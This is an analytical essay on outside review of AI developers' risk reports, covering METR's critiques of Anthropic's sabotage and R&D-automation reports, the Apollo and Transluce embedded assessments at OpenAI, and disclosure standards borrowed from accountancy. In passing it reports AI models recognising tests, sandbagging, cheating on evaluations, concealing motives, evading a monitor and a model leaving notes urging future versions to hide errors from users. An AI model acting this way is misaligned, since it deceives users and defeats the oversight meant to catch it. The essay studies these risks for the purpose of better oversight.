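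Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 posed little sabotage risk rested on three claims. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the overall conclusion and that each of the nine routes to catastrophe Anthropic had considered carried little risk, but it rejected several of Anthropic's arguments.

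For example, Anthropic cited the model's weakness against jailbreaks as a sign of its limited ability. METR thought this was barely evidence, because being easy to trick has little to do with the ability to do complex work. Anthropic also argued that a model with bad intentions would gain little by deliberately doing badly on tests, since the company would then give it less work and fewer chances to cause harm. METR replied that such a model might prefer to hide its ability and wait for a better opportunity.

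Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about hidden motives. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4 could hide a bad motive only by working out a strategy without writing it down, and that this was very unlikely for a model that struggled with complex tasks. METR thought that hiding a motive might not take a strategy, because training could have made the model keep quiet about such things out of habit. The model could have learned to recognise tests in the same way.

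Part of this was a question of fact, and the two sides settled it. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to stop writing down a bad idea without making it give up the idea. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, so it revised parts of its report. But neither side could tell how much the model had learned to conceal.

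A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose both sides start with a 1 per cent chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, and that a harmless model always passes the alignment tests. If a dangerous model would pass with probability *q*, then after a pass the chance that the model is dangerous is

0.01*q* / (0.01*q* + 0.99)

If *q* is 5 per cent, the chance falls to about 0.05 per cent. If *q* is 80 per cent, perhaps because the model recognises the tests, it falls only to about 0.8 per cent. The second estimate is 16 times the first, although both sides have seen the same clean result.

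Anthropic had tried to measure something like *q* by training models to have a hidden fault and asking auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded. METR was unimpressed because the planted faults were broad, common and easy to trigger. It worried about rarer and subtler faults, and researchers cannot plant a realistic sample of faults that no one has seen yet.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. The second reason gets weaker as models become more capable, so METR's agreement in 2025 offers little reassurance about models released since.

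### How much evidence is enough

Anthropic published a sabotage report on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the original version, and METR later reviewed a revised one. It agreed with the conclusion both times, but said it was confident partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

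Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's alignment tests. METR marked this claim "Uncertain" both before and after the revision. It had seen misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. In its own time-horizon tests, for instance, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

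New information didn't always bring the two sides closer to agreement. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete a forbidden side task had methodological flaws, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

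The disagreement was sharper over research and development (R&D). In a separate document, its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 employees whether the model, with modest extra tooling, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

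Of the 16 employees, three at first said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

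Correcting the count would not make the survey strong enough. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40 per cent, they would all have ticked it. Anthropic had also asked only the employees who gave alarming answers to reconsider. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1 per cent.

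METR also doubted that the survey had asked the right question. If AI systems did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research, that would not be full automation, but it could still speed up AI progress dangerously. METR returned to the issue in November, when it examined the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

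METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about R&D if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field.

| METR's review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's verdict | What changed after METR's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low risk, not negligible | Agrees | Significant issues fell from 6 to 3, minor ones from 17 to 9 |
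| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low risk, not negligible | Agrees, partly because of a clean record in public use | METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues |
| May 2026: R&D automation by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Very low risk | Agrees, but finds the report's evidence inadequate | METR expected corrections that would remove 1 significant and 1 minor issue |

All three reviews agreed with Anthropic's verdict, but in both 2026 reviews METR relied partly on what had happened since the launch, evidence that Anthropic could not have had when it decided to release the model.

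How much evidence is enough also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so two people who agree about every test result can still disagree about a release. If the release brings a benefit *B* and a catastrophe would do harm *H*, the release is worthwhile on average only if the chance of catastrophe is below *B*/*H*. Someone who thinks the harm would be 100 times the benefit should accept any chance below 1 per cent, including the pessimistic 0.8 per cent in the earlier example, but someone who thinks it would be 1,000 times the benefit should accept only a chance below 0.1 per cent.

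Verbal labels make such differences harder to see. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but acknowledged that the evidence could plausibly support the old rating too (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

### Rivals who agreed on their predictions

A builder and a reviewer could try to avoid these arguments by agreeing beforehand what each result would mean. Neuroscientists tried this with two theories of consciousness. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a central part. In *integrated information theory*, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system influence one another as a whole, and it arises mainly towards the back of the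 brain.

Supporters of both theories helped design the experiments and committed to predictions in advance. Researchers who favoured neither theory, working as the Cogitate Consortium, then ran the tests and published the results in *Nature* in April 2025. They used three methods to record the brain activity of 256 people looking at images.

Both theories made some correct predictions and some wrong ones. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image disappeared, but the burst was mostly missing.

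Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory suggested that the electrodes had covered too little of the relevant area to detect the synchrony. 124 researchers had signed an open letter in 2023, after the first results came out, calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They also complained that the experiments tested predictions with no real logical connection to the theory's core ideas. If they were right, even a successful prediction would have done little to support the theory.

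The collaboration was still worthwhile because both sides had to explain failures they had agreed beforehand would count against them. But they hadn't agreed on what they would abandon if a theory's prediction failed. Builders and reviewers could make the same mistake by agreeing exactly how to count the times an agent strays, but not how a high count would change the overall estimate of risk. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to identify which evidence would change Anthropic's conclusion if that evidence turned out differently. Anthropic could identify it before running the tests.

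### What the reviewer may examine

When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would admit outside assessors, Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months. By early December, the two organizations were arguing in public about what the assessors could look at. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

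Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Infobae reports that he said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that someone would try to influence the decision in public during talks.

Both descriptions of the access could be accurate. The run is for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and even the largest such run is one part of one model's training. They disagree about whether access to this run is enough for the four claims Apollo has to assess.

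One of the claims is that "Training did not incentivize subversion", where subversion means covertly working against the developers' intentions. If "training" means this run, its records might be enough to check the claim. But another claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and OpenAI's staff use more than one model. Evidence can also lead from one model to the next. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol left instructions during its training advising future versions to hide errors from users. An investigator who found such a note would want to see how later models responded to it.

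OpenAI can point out that Apollo accepted terms limiting its access to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI's largest run is also a sensible place to start a pilot. Apollo can answer that Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access", and an employee looking into subversion could presumably follow a lead from one model to another. Transluce, another assessor, has also said its access fell short of that standard.

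Nightingale, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, sided with Apollo. It judged the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo, whose review still had months to run, would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Neither Apollo nor OpenAI had publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had set a firm limit or Apollo hadn't yet tested OpenAI's offer to consider more access. OpenAI had not said which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. The talks were still open on 4 December.

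Sampling could turn part of this dispute into a question of fact. The Hugging Face investigators discovered how much they were missing by drawing random messages and checking whether they had the matching transcripts. Someone could also draw 100 random cases from everything OpenAI's monitors had flagged during internal use and count how many involved models or periods outside Apollo's scope. If 60 did, Apollo's access would clearly be too narrow for a claim about internal use. But OpenAI would have to allow sampling from all its records, and Apollo may not be entitled to that.

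### Remedies

The easiest remedy is for the reviewer to publish her dissent beside the builder's report, as METR did. METR rates the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement with the conclusion separately, so it can accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. It also published reviews of both the original and revised versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report (METR, 2026). An appendix to the second review lists the criticisms METR dropped after Anthropic's revisions, so readers can see what changed.

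Dissent is less useful if the builder can suppress it. Anthropic had the right to veto both of METR's 2026 reviews of its risk reports. It did not do so, but METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Better terms are possible, since none of the several companies covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had the right to approve that report. Even when reviewers can publish their dissent uncensored, the builder still makes the decision.

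A third reviewer could help when two parties read the same evidence differently, particularly if she records her own judgement before she sees theirs. But if she sides with one of them, that is still only two opinions against one, and she may share their blind spots. She is less useful in a dispute about access. Nightingale could say that Apollo had been given too little access, but it could not supply the missing records.

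A named arbiter would suit the Apollo dispute better, because much of it concerns what OpenAI agreed to provide. The parties to large construction contracts often appoint a standing board to rule on disputes while the work continues. An arbiter for AI reviews could look at a refused request in confidence and decide within days, which matters when the whole review lasts four months. But the AI developer would have to agree in advance to follow the arbiter's rulings, and would probably insist on exceptions for security and trade secrets. The arbiter could decide what the contract allows, but would have no special authority on how dangerous a model is.

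The reviewer could instead take the disagreement to a committee of the builder's board, which can delay a release. Anthropic has a similar body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers (Signal and Syntax, *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review*, 2026). It had not requested one for the August report (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026), although METR later examined what that report said about acceleration. Such bodies usually hear the company's account first, and company directors also have a duty to its shareholders. At a minimum, the reviewer should be able to address the committee directly and disclose publicly that she did.

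Finally, a rule could specify who bears the burden of proof. At present, if Apollo reports that it couldn't reach a conclusion, OpenAI can carry on as before. If a rule treated every unresolved safety claim as unsupported, OpenAI would have to withdraw the claim or provide more evidence, which would give it a reason to widen Apollo's access. The same rule would have prevented Anthropic from relying on its survey of 16 people to call the risk from automated R&D very low, even though METR agreed with that conclusion.

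No builder could prove that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, so the rule would need a stated threshold, such as a chance of catastrophe below 0.1 per cent. Somebody other than the builder would have to decide whether the evidence met that threshold. If the reviewer decided, she could hold up a release worth billions of dollars, which would give the builder a much stronger reason to choose a lenient reviewer.

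## Disclosing the limits of a review

If Apollo reports that it could not reach a conclusion about OpenAI's models, readers will want to know why. It may have run out of time, or OpenAI may have refused it the records it needed, and a regulator would respond differently to each. A reviewer who does reach a conclusion should also explain how she reached it, because readers need to know that to judge how far to trust it.

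### What a reader needs to know

Suppose a reviewer publishes one sentence about a coding agent: "In 300 jobs, we found no case of the agent acting outside its task." The sentence can be true and still mislead people because of what she leaves out.

Readers should know who paid for the work, since the pollution auditors in Gujarat showed how much a paying client can influence a result. They should also know about help other than fees, such as the free use of OpenAI's models that the Hugging Face investigators disclosed. If the investigators had said only that they were unpaid, their disclosure would have been true but incomplete.

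A review should also disclose past dealings between the assessor and the developer, including deals that fell through. thezvi cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Some readers will take the refusal as a sign of independence and others will worry about OpenAI's interest, but they need to know about the episode to judge it. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo and OpenAI have worked together on stress-testing OpenAI's training against *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. That experience will help Apollo, but Apollo may now be examining some training that it helped to improve.

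Critics have ties as well. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) ends by disclosing that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright. A reader who sees this can check the article's factual claims against other sources. For example, the article reports that OpenAI approves members of the assessors' teams, and Transluce's announcement confirms this for Transluce's team.

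A review's scope can mislead people even when the reviewer does excellent work within it. At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. If METR finds little and a newspaper reports that it "found no misalignment at OpenAI", readers will give OpenAI credit for a survey that nobody carried out.

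A builder that approves the reviewer's staff can reject someone who might pass secrets to a rival, but it can also reject whoever was hardest on it last time. Readers who see only a list of the people who took part can't tell which of these happened, so the reviewer should also say whether the builder rejected anyone.

The reviewer should also say which version of the model she tested and how long she had. If the model never strayed in 300 jobs, that is much weaker evidence when she had two days with the public product than when she had a month with the version the builder's staff use. She should list what she asked for and did not get. Suppose she wanted the builder's logs of internal use, the builder refused, and she ran the 300 jobs as a substitute. If she describes only the jobs, readers will assume they were the test she wanted. The refusal doesn't prove that the logs contain anything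 bad, but if she reports it, the next reviewer will know where to look.

The builder usually reads a draft of the review before publication. This can catch mistakes but also soften the wording, so readers should know who commented, whether any conclusion changed as a result, and roughly how much the builder removed. After the summer pilot in which METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. CNA reports that the two nonprofits could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. One weakness they found could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether the rest of the report contains minor details or another weakness just as serious.

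Finally, the reviewer should name the questions she couldn't answer. Constantin explains that the principles for outside assessors OpenAI published in September define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, stated with its assumptions and limits. If a builder gives a reviewer four such claims and she reports on three, many readers will assume the fourth passed.

A fuller version of her one sentence might read like this:

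> We ran 300 jobs that we designed on the released version over four days, with the builder's filters on, and found no case of the agent acting outside its task. The builder charged us nothing for computing and paid no fee. It approved both members of our team, read the draft and removed two transcripts. The removals do not affect the count. The builder refused our request for logs of internal use. We do not know how the agent behaves in jobs that last more than an hour.

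This version is four sentences longer than the original, and a customer whose agents work overnight would learn from its last sentence that the review does not cover her case.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, includes many of these disclosures in its AEF-1 standard. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published examples of what it involves and how SecureBio meets them.

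The first is sufficient access and resources. SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one the builder will release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone bypassed them. It discloses which version it used for each test and says publicly if its access was inadequate. Without that information, readers could mistake a model's refusal to answer for an inability to answer.

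The second covers conflicts of interest. The evaluator discloses its funding, or lack of it, and any other relevant conflict in every public report. No developer may control the evaluator's research through money or a role in the organisation.

The third is analytic autonomy. SecureBio chooses its methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and text. Developers can read a report before publication to flag confidential business information, but they can't rewrite it.

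The fourth heading covers methods and results. The evaluator names the tests, the software around the model, the tools and the settings, and gives the scores. It also states how long it had access and how any shortage of time or resources probably affected its judgement of the risk. That effect is easy to leave out, but without it, many readers would not know how much having four days with GPT-6 Astra affected SecureBio's judgement.

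The fifth is about sensitive information, which the evaluator may have to leave out of its report. If a model gives correct instructions for making a virus more dangerous, nobody should publish them as evidence. SecureBio also withholds protected intellectual property. But developers have no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio indicates whether any cuts materially affect its conclusions.

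SecureBio keeps one set of test tasks to itself and regularly compares models' scores on it with their scores on the rest, because a large gap could mean that a model has already seen the other tasks. It gives builders only summary figures, so that they can't tune a model for particular tasks. Where disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the builder's, to stop anyone taking its findings out of context. It issues corrections when it finds errors or changes its mind.

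Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit also promises to report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

An evaluator that adopts AEF-1 commits only itself, not the company it reviews. Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio is in that tier for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It can refuse to delete an unfavourable finding, but Anthropic could still block publication. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights afterwards. Announcing a review at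 the start makes it harder to suppress, and this one is already public knowledge, so people will notice if nothing comes of it.

### Three embedded programmes

METR's team was in place at Anthropic by 15 October 2026. Transluce and Apollo announced their agreements with OpenAI on 13 and 16 November. The table compares the terms. A dash means that the table doesn't list a term, though the agreement may still include one.

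| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Code, data, training results and checkpoints (saved versions of a model), for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models with their raw chain of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
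| Payment | METR says it takes no funding from the big AI companies, but it gets free use of models | — | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Approval of staff | — | — | OpenAI approves each person |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can challenge cuts publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
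| Unreleased models | — | Access to selected ones | Access to at least one, but no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Statements by employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may talk to; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof to publish what they tell it | OpenAI approves the researchers in advance |
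| Escalation | — | OpenAI has a general protocol for disputes | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee, which Transluce can also approach directly |

METR has the broadest access of the three. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets, but that Anthropic later became more flexible. Clubic adds that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so. METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means the colleagues best placed to check the team's work can't do so.

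Anthropic compares the arrangement to financial regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement.

The redaction terms differ more than they first appear to. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI could ask Transluce to remove nearly any evidence. Anthropic must fit each cut into a category it set before METR found anything. OpenAI has promised Apollo that it won't request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. But a training record can be both embarrassing and confidential, and outsiders will have trouble telling which prompted a request.

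The rule on internal-only models could matter a great deal. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in a model like that one, it would tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which would receive its complete findings, but it could not publish the result. The public report would cover only released models, so a favourable report would not be evidence about the models that only OpenAI's staff can use.

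Apollo's rules on contact with OpenAI employees are unusually detailed. Apollo may suggest people for OpenAI's list of approved contacts, according to UA.News. If someone who is not on the list approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. OpenAI has a fair reason to be careful, because an employee may be guessing about another team's work and a casual remark shouldn't become the company's official position. But the rule also prevents employees from raising worries with Apollo in confidence. The day before Anthropic announced METR's access, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

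### Apollo's "meta-transparency"

Apollo uses the term *meta-transparency* for its right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. OpenAI can require Apollo to keep a document secret, but Apollo can still tell readers that something is missing and how much it matters.

Reviewers have not always had the right to disclose the limits of their reviews. In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the definition of confidential information included "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". A tester bound by that wording might have needed permission even to tell readers that OpenAI had approved the report.

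Apollo plans two public reports, one on what training rewarded and the other on testing, internal use and whether anyone could detect a model's subversive reasoning. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, Apollo says each report will include the questions it couldn't assess. It may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and report that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee said.

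Suppose employees tell Apollo ten things about a claim, five reassuring and five worrying, and Apollo can't verify any of them itself. OpenAI confirms all the reassuring ones and one of the worrying ones. A report with only the confirmed statements would show five points in OpenAI's favour and one against. If Apollo adds that OpenAI declined to confirm four others, readers will be much less reassured, even though they don't know what the four were.

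Apollo's right to disclose limits on its access is only as useful as the detail it gives. "Limits on access affected our conclusions" could mean that Apollo lacked one spreadsheet or that it lacked the main evidence. Apollo could tell readers more, without giving away any secrets, by stating how many requests OpenAI refused and the general reason for each refusal. A reviewer may still prefer the vague statement because it hopes to be invited back.

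### "Employee-like" access

Transluce states that its access "is not comparable" to the employee-like access that Altman had promised. Apollo had set the same standard for itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, argues that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access", and that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence. Seven weeks after that, Apollo accepted a narrower arrangement and called it an ambitious first step.

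Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The messages matter because people often express their first doubts in a chat. For example, OpenAI's staff let the July cybersecurity test continue after an early alert, and their reasons might appear only in those messages.

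thezvi's main complaint is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI had itself raised a closely related question in September, when it listed whether a team had actually kept to the conditions of a safety case among the things outsiders should examine. A *safety case* is the structured argument that a company is managing the risks of some activity adequately.

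The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had all been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, and all regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi summarises their shared objection as a concern that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants hidden. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators in that investigation, argues that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He thinks OpenAI now finds the promise awkward and would like to drop it quietly. Mikita Balesni recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why they were having those conversations when Altman had already made the commitment, and nobody had a good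 answer.

The disclosure rules apply here too. The researchers know the company from the inside, but they have a grievance against it because it dismissed them. Their account of the internal discussions is hard to check, but the assessors' published terms support their claim about access.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access, and OpenAI has a preliminary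 agreement with METR for another test of its monitoring. According to ITPro, OpenAI also presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which did not require giving assessors the access an employee has.

These are reasonable grounds for starting small, but they don't make the current access employee-like. Part of the problem is that "employee-like" is vague, since no employee sees everything. Anthropic at least compares the access to that of its own risk assessment teams and lists the exceptions. METR's proposal in October was similar. According to Mother Jones, evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. If OpenAI adopted that definition and published its exceptions, people could see how far each assessor's access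 fell short.

### When the evidence goes but the conclusion stays

Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to remove the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in the report. Suppose Apollo concludes that training did reward subversion, and OpenAI asks it to take out the training records because a rival could use them to build a similar model. Even if the request is honest, readers are left with a serious accusation they can't check, and if OpenAI replies that Apollo misread the records, Apollo can't publish them to defend itself.

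People are less likely to notice missing pages when the conclusion is favourable, because few readers ask for proof of good news. Those pages may still contain the assumption that the rest of the argument depends on. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports illustrate the risk, since METR repeatedly agreed with the conclusion while finding parts of the argument weak. Someone who saw only the conclusion would not have known about those weaknesses.

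A conclusion still has some value when the evidence for it is withheld. Readers of METR's redacted November report on Anthropic could not check all the underlying figures, but they could tell whether the company had overstated or understated how fast its work was speeding up.

The trust a redacted finding deserves depends mostly on the reviewer's record. If one in five of her adverse findings proved wrong when other people could examine the evidence, a reader might give a redacted adverse finding about an 80 per cent chance of being right. This assumes that redacted findings are as reliable as the rest. They may be less reliable, because a reviewer can get careless when she knows that nobody will check her work.

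A reviewer who has read confidential records can state two conclusions, one that the published evidence supports and one based on everything she read. For example, she might write that the public material leaves the risk uncertain but that she considers it low after reading the full records. Readers can then see how much they are taking on trust. She can also describe what is missing from the public material by type and quantity, such as "14 transcripts and a list of training rewards". Where exact figures are secret, she can round them or describe them in words.

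Someone other than the reviewer can read the full version of a review. Transluce's full review will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A second evaluator, bound by the same duty of confidentiality, would be more independent of OpenAI. She could study the hidden evidence and write down what she thinks it shows before reading the first reviewer's conclusion. The public would learn whether the two agreed, and OpenAI would not have to reveal anything more.

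Secrets also lose their value over time. One of OpenAI's contract extracts from 2025 lifts the duty of confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets, and a redacted report could likewise carry a date on which the builder must reconsider each redaction. Until then, a fair rule would bar a builder from publicly disputing any finding whose evidence it has removed, unless it restores that evidence.

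## Saying that no independent review took place

Many of the results that builders publish have had no outside reviewer, so there are no redactions or refused requests to disclose. The builder still has to tell readers that no outside review took place, in words that nobody will mistake for a claim that one did. Accountants have had standard wording for this situation for decades.

### Audit, review, compilation, preparation

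A private company in the United States can hire an accountant for four kinds of work on its accounts. They differ in *assurance*, or how much confidence a reader can justifiably have in the figures because of that work.

| Service | What the accountant does | Assurance | If she is not independent of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Inspects, observes, examines source documents, confirms figures with outsiders | High, or "reasonable" | She may not do it |
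| Review | Looks for odd patterns in the figures and questions managers | Limited | She may not do it |
| Compilation | Arranges the managers' figures as accounts and attaches a short report | None | She may do it, but her report must disclose it |
| Preparation | Draws up the accounts without a report | None | She may do it and need not disclose it |

An accountant's review is a fairly light check. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Changes on Tap for Compilation and Review Standards* (2010), the accountant has to look further if unpaid customer bills have jumped and the manager's explanation is unconvincing. But she doesn't study the company's internal controls or assess the risk of fraud. Surgent's *Guide and Update to Compilations, Reviews, and Preparations* (2026), a course text for accountants, notes that a review gives "limited" assurance but the standards never define how much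 that is. People in AI use "review" far more loosely, for anything from reading a document to spending six days in a company's offices.

A preparation comes with no report, so every page of the accounts normally has to carry the words "no assurance is provided". A 2014 standard created this category, partly because of shared software. Under the old rule, an accountant who prepared a set of accounts and handed them over had to do at least a compilation. Journal of Accountancy's *A bright line in SSARSs* (2014) points out that when a client's bookkeeper and the accountant both made entries in the same online system and the bookkeeper printed the result, accountants couldn't agree on whether the accountant, the bookkeeper or the program had prepared it. Under the new standard, the category depends on what the client engaged the accountant to do. The same rule is useful for AI, where a builder's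 staff, an outside firm and a language model may all have marked some of the same transcripts. The builder should say which part of the work the outside firm agreed to answer for.

### "We are not independent"

Surgent stresses that an accountant who compiles a company's accounts must disclose if she is not independent of the company, even though a compilation gives no assurance. Otherwise, her name on the report could lead readers to trust the figures more than her work justifies.

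For listed companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 3320* prescribes the wording. The accountant writes "We are not independent with respect to XYZ Company", adds that she has not audited the accounts, and declines to give an opinion on them. She must not describe any checks she did, because readers might take them for an audit. She also must not explain why she lacks independence, because the reasons might confuse readers about how much the lack of independence matters. She normally may not say that she noticed nothing wrong, which accountants call *negative assurance*, because that would undo the disclaimer.

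For more than 30 years, accountants who compiled private companies' accounts were also barred from saying why they were not independent of a client. Then their professional body learned that bankers wanted the reasons. Many bankers worried less about an accountant who had helped to run a client's bookkeeping controls than about one with a financial interest in the client. Since 2010, accountants have been allowed to give their reasons in a compilation report, but if they give one, they must give them all.

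The same committee had also proposed letting non-independent accountants carry out reviews, mainly to help small businesses whose accountants had worked on their internal controls. Commenters were divided, and the committee left the proposal out of the final standard.

A firm can be held liable even if it disclaims any independent review. In the *1136 Tenants'* case, an accounting firm had kept the books for a managing agent who was embezzling from the tenants' corporation. According to CAMICO, an insurer of accountants, the accounts carried the statement "No independent verifications were undertaken". The court still held the firm liable. Its staff had noticed missing invoices and not told the owners. A reviewer who disclaims any opinion on an AI system should likewise report any warning signs she happened to see.

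### How far the ladder fits AI

A consultancy that collects and presents a builder's test results has done something like an accountant's compilation, even if its report is long. An evaluator who questions the staff and looks for figures that don't fit has done something like an accountant's review. An audit would require her to select her own transcripts, rerun tests and trace results back to the logs.

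The labels work in accountancy because published standards specify the work behind each one. AI evaluation has only proposals, such as the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues, so "limited assurance" tells readers very little unless the builder also describes the work. The PCAOB's worry about descriptions still applies, since several paragraphs about careful testing can leave the impression that someone independent did it. The simplest precaution is to state that no independent review took place before describing the work. In a compilation report, the accountant's lack of independence is disclosed in the last paragraph, according to Caseware's *Compilation report checklist matrix required elements*. That does no harm in a one-paragraph report, but few people read a system card to the end.

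The PCAOB's ban on opinions from accountants who are not independent would be too strict for AI at present. A listed company can hire another auditor, but the only people able to test an AI system for a particular danger may have worked for its developer, as Apollo had worked with OpenAI on training against scheming. The compilation rule is a better fit, because it would let a reviewer do the work and publish her findings as long as she disclosed that she was not independent and why.

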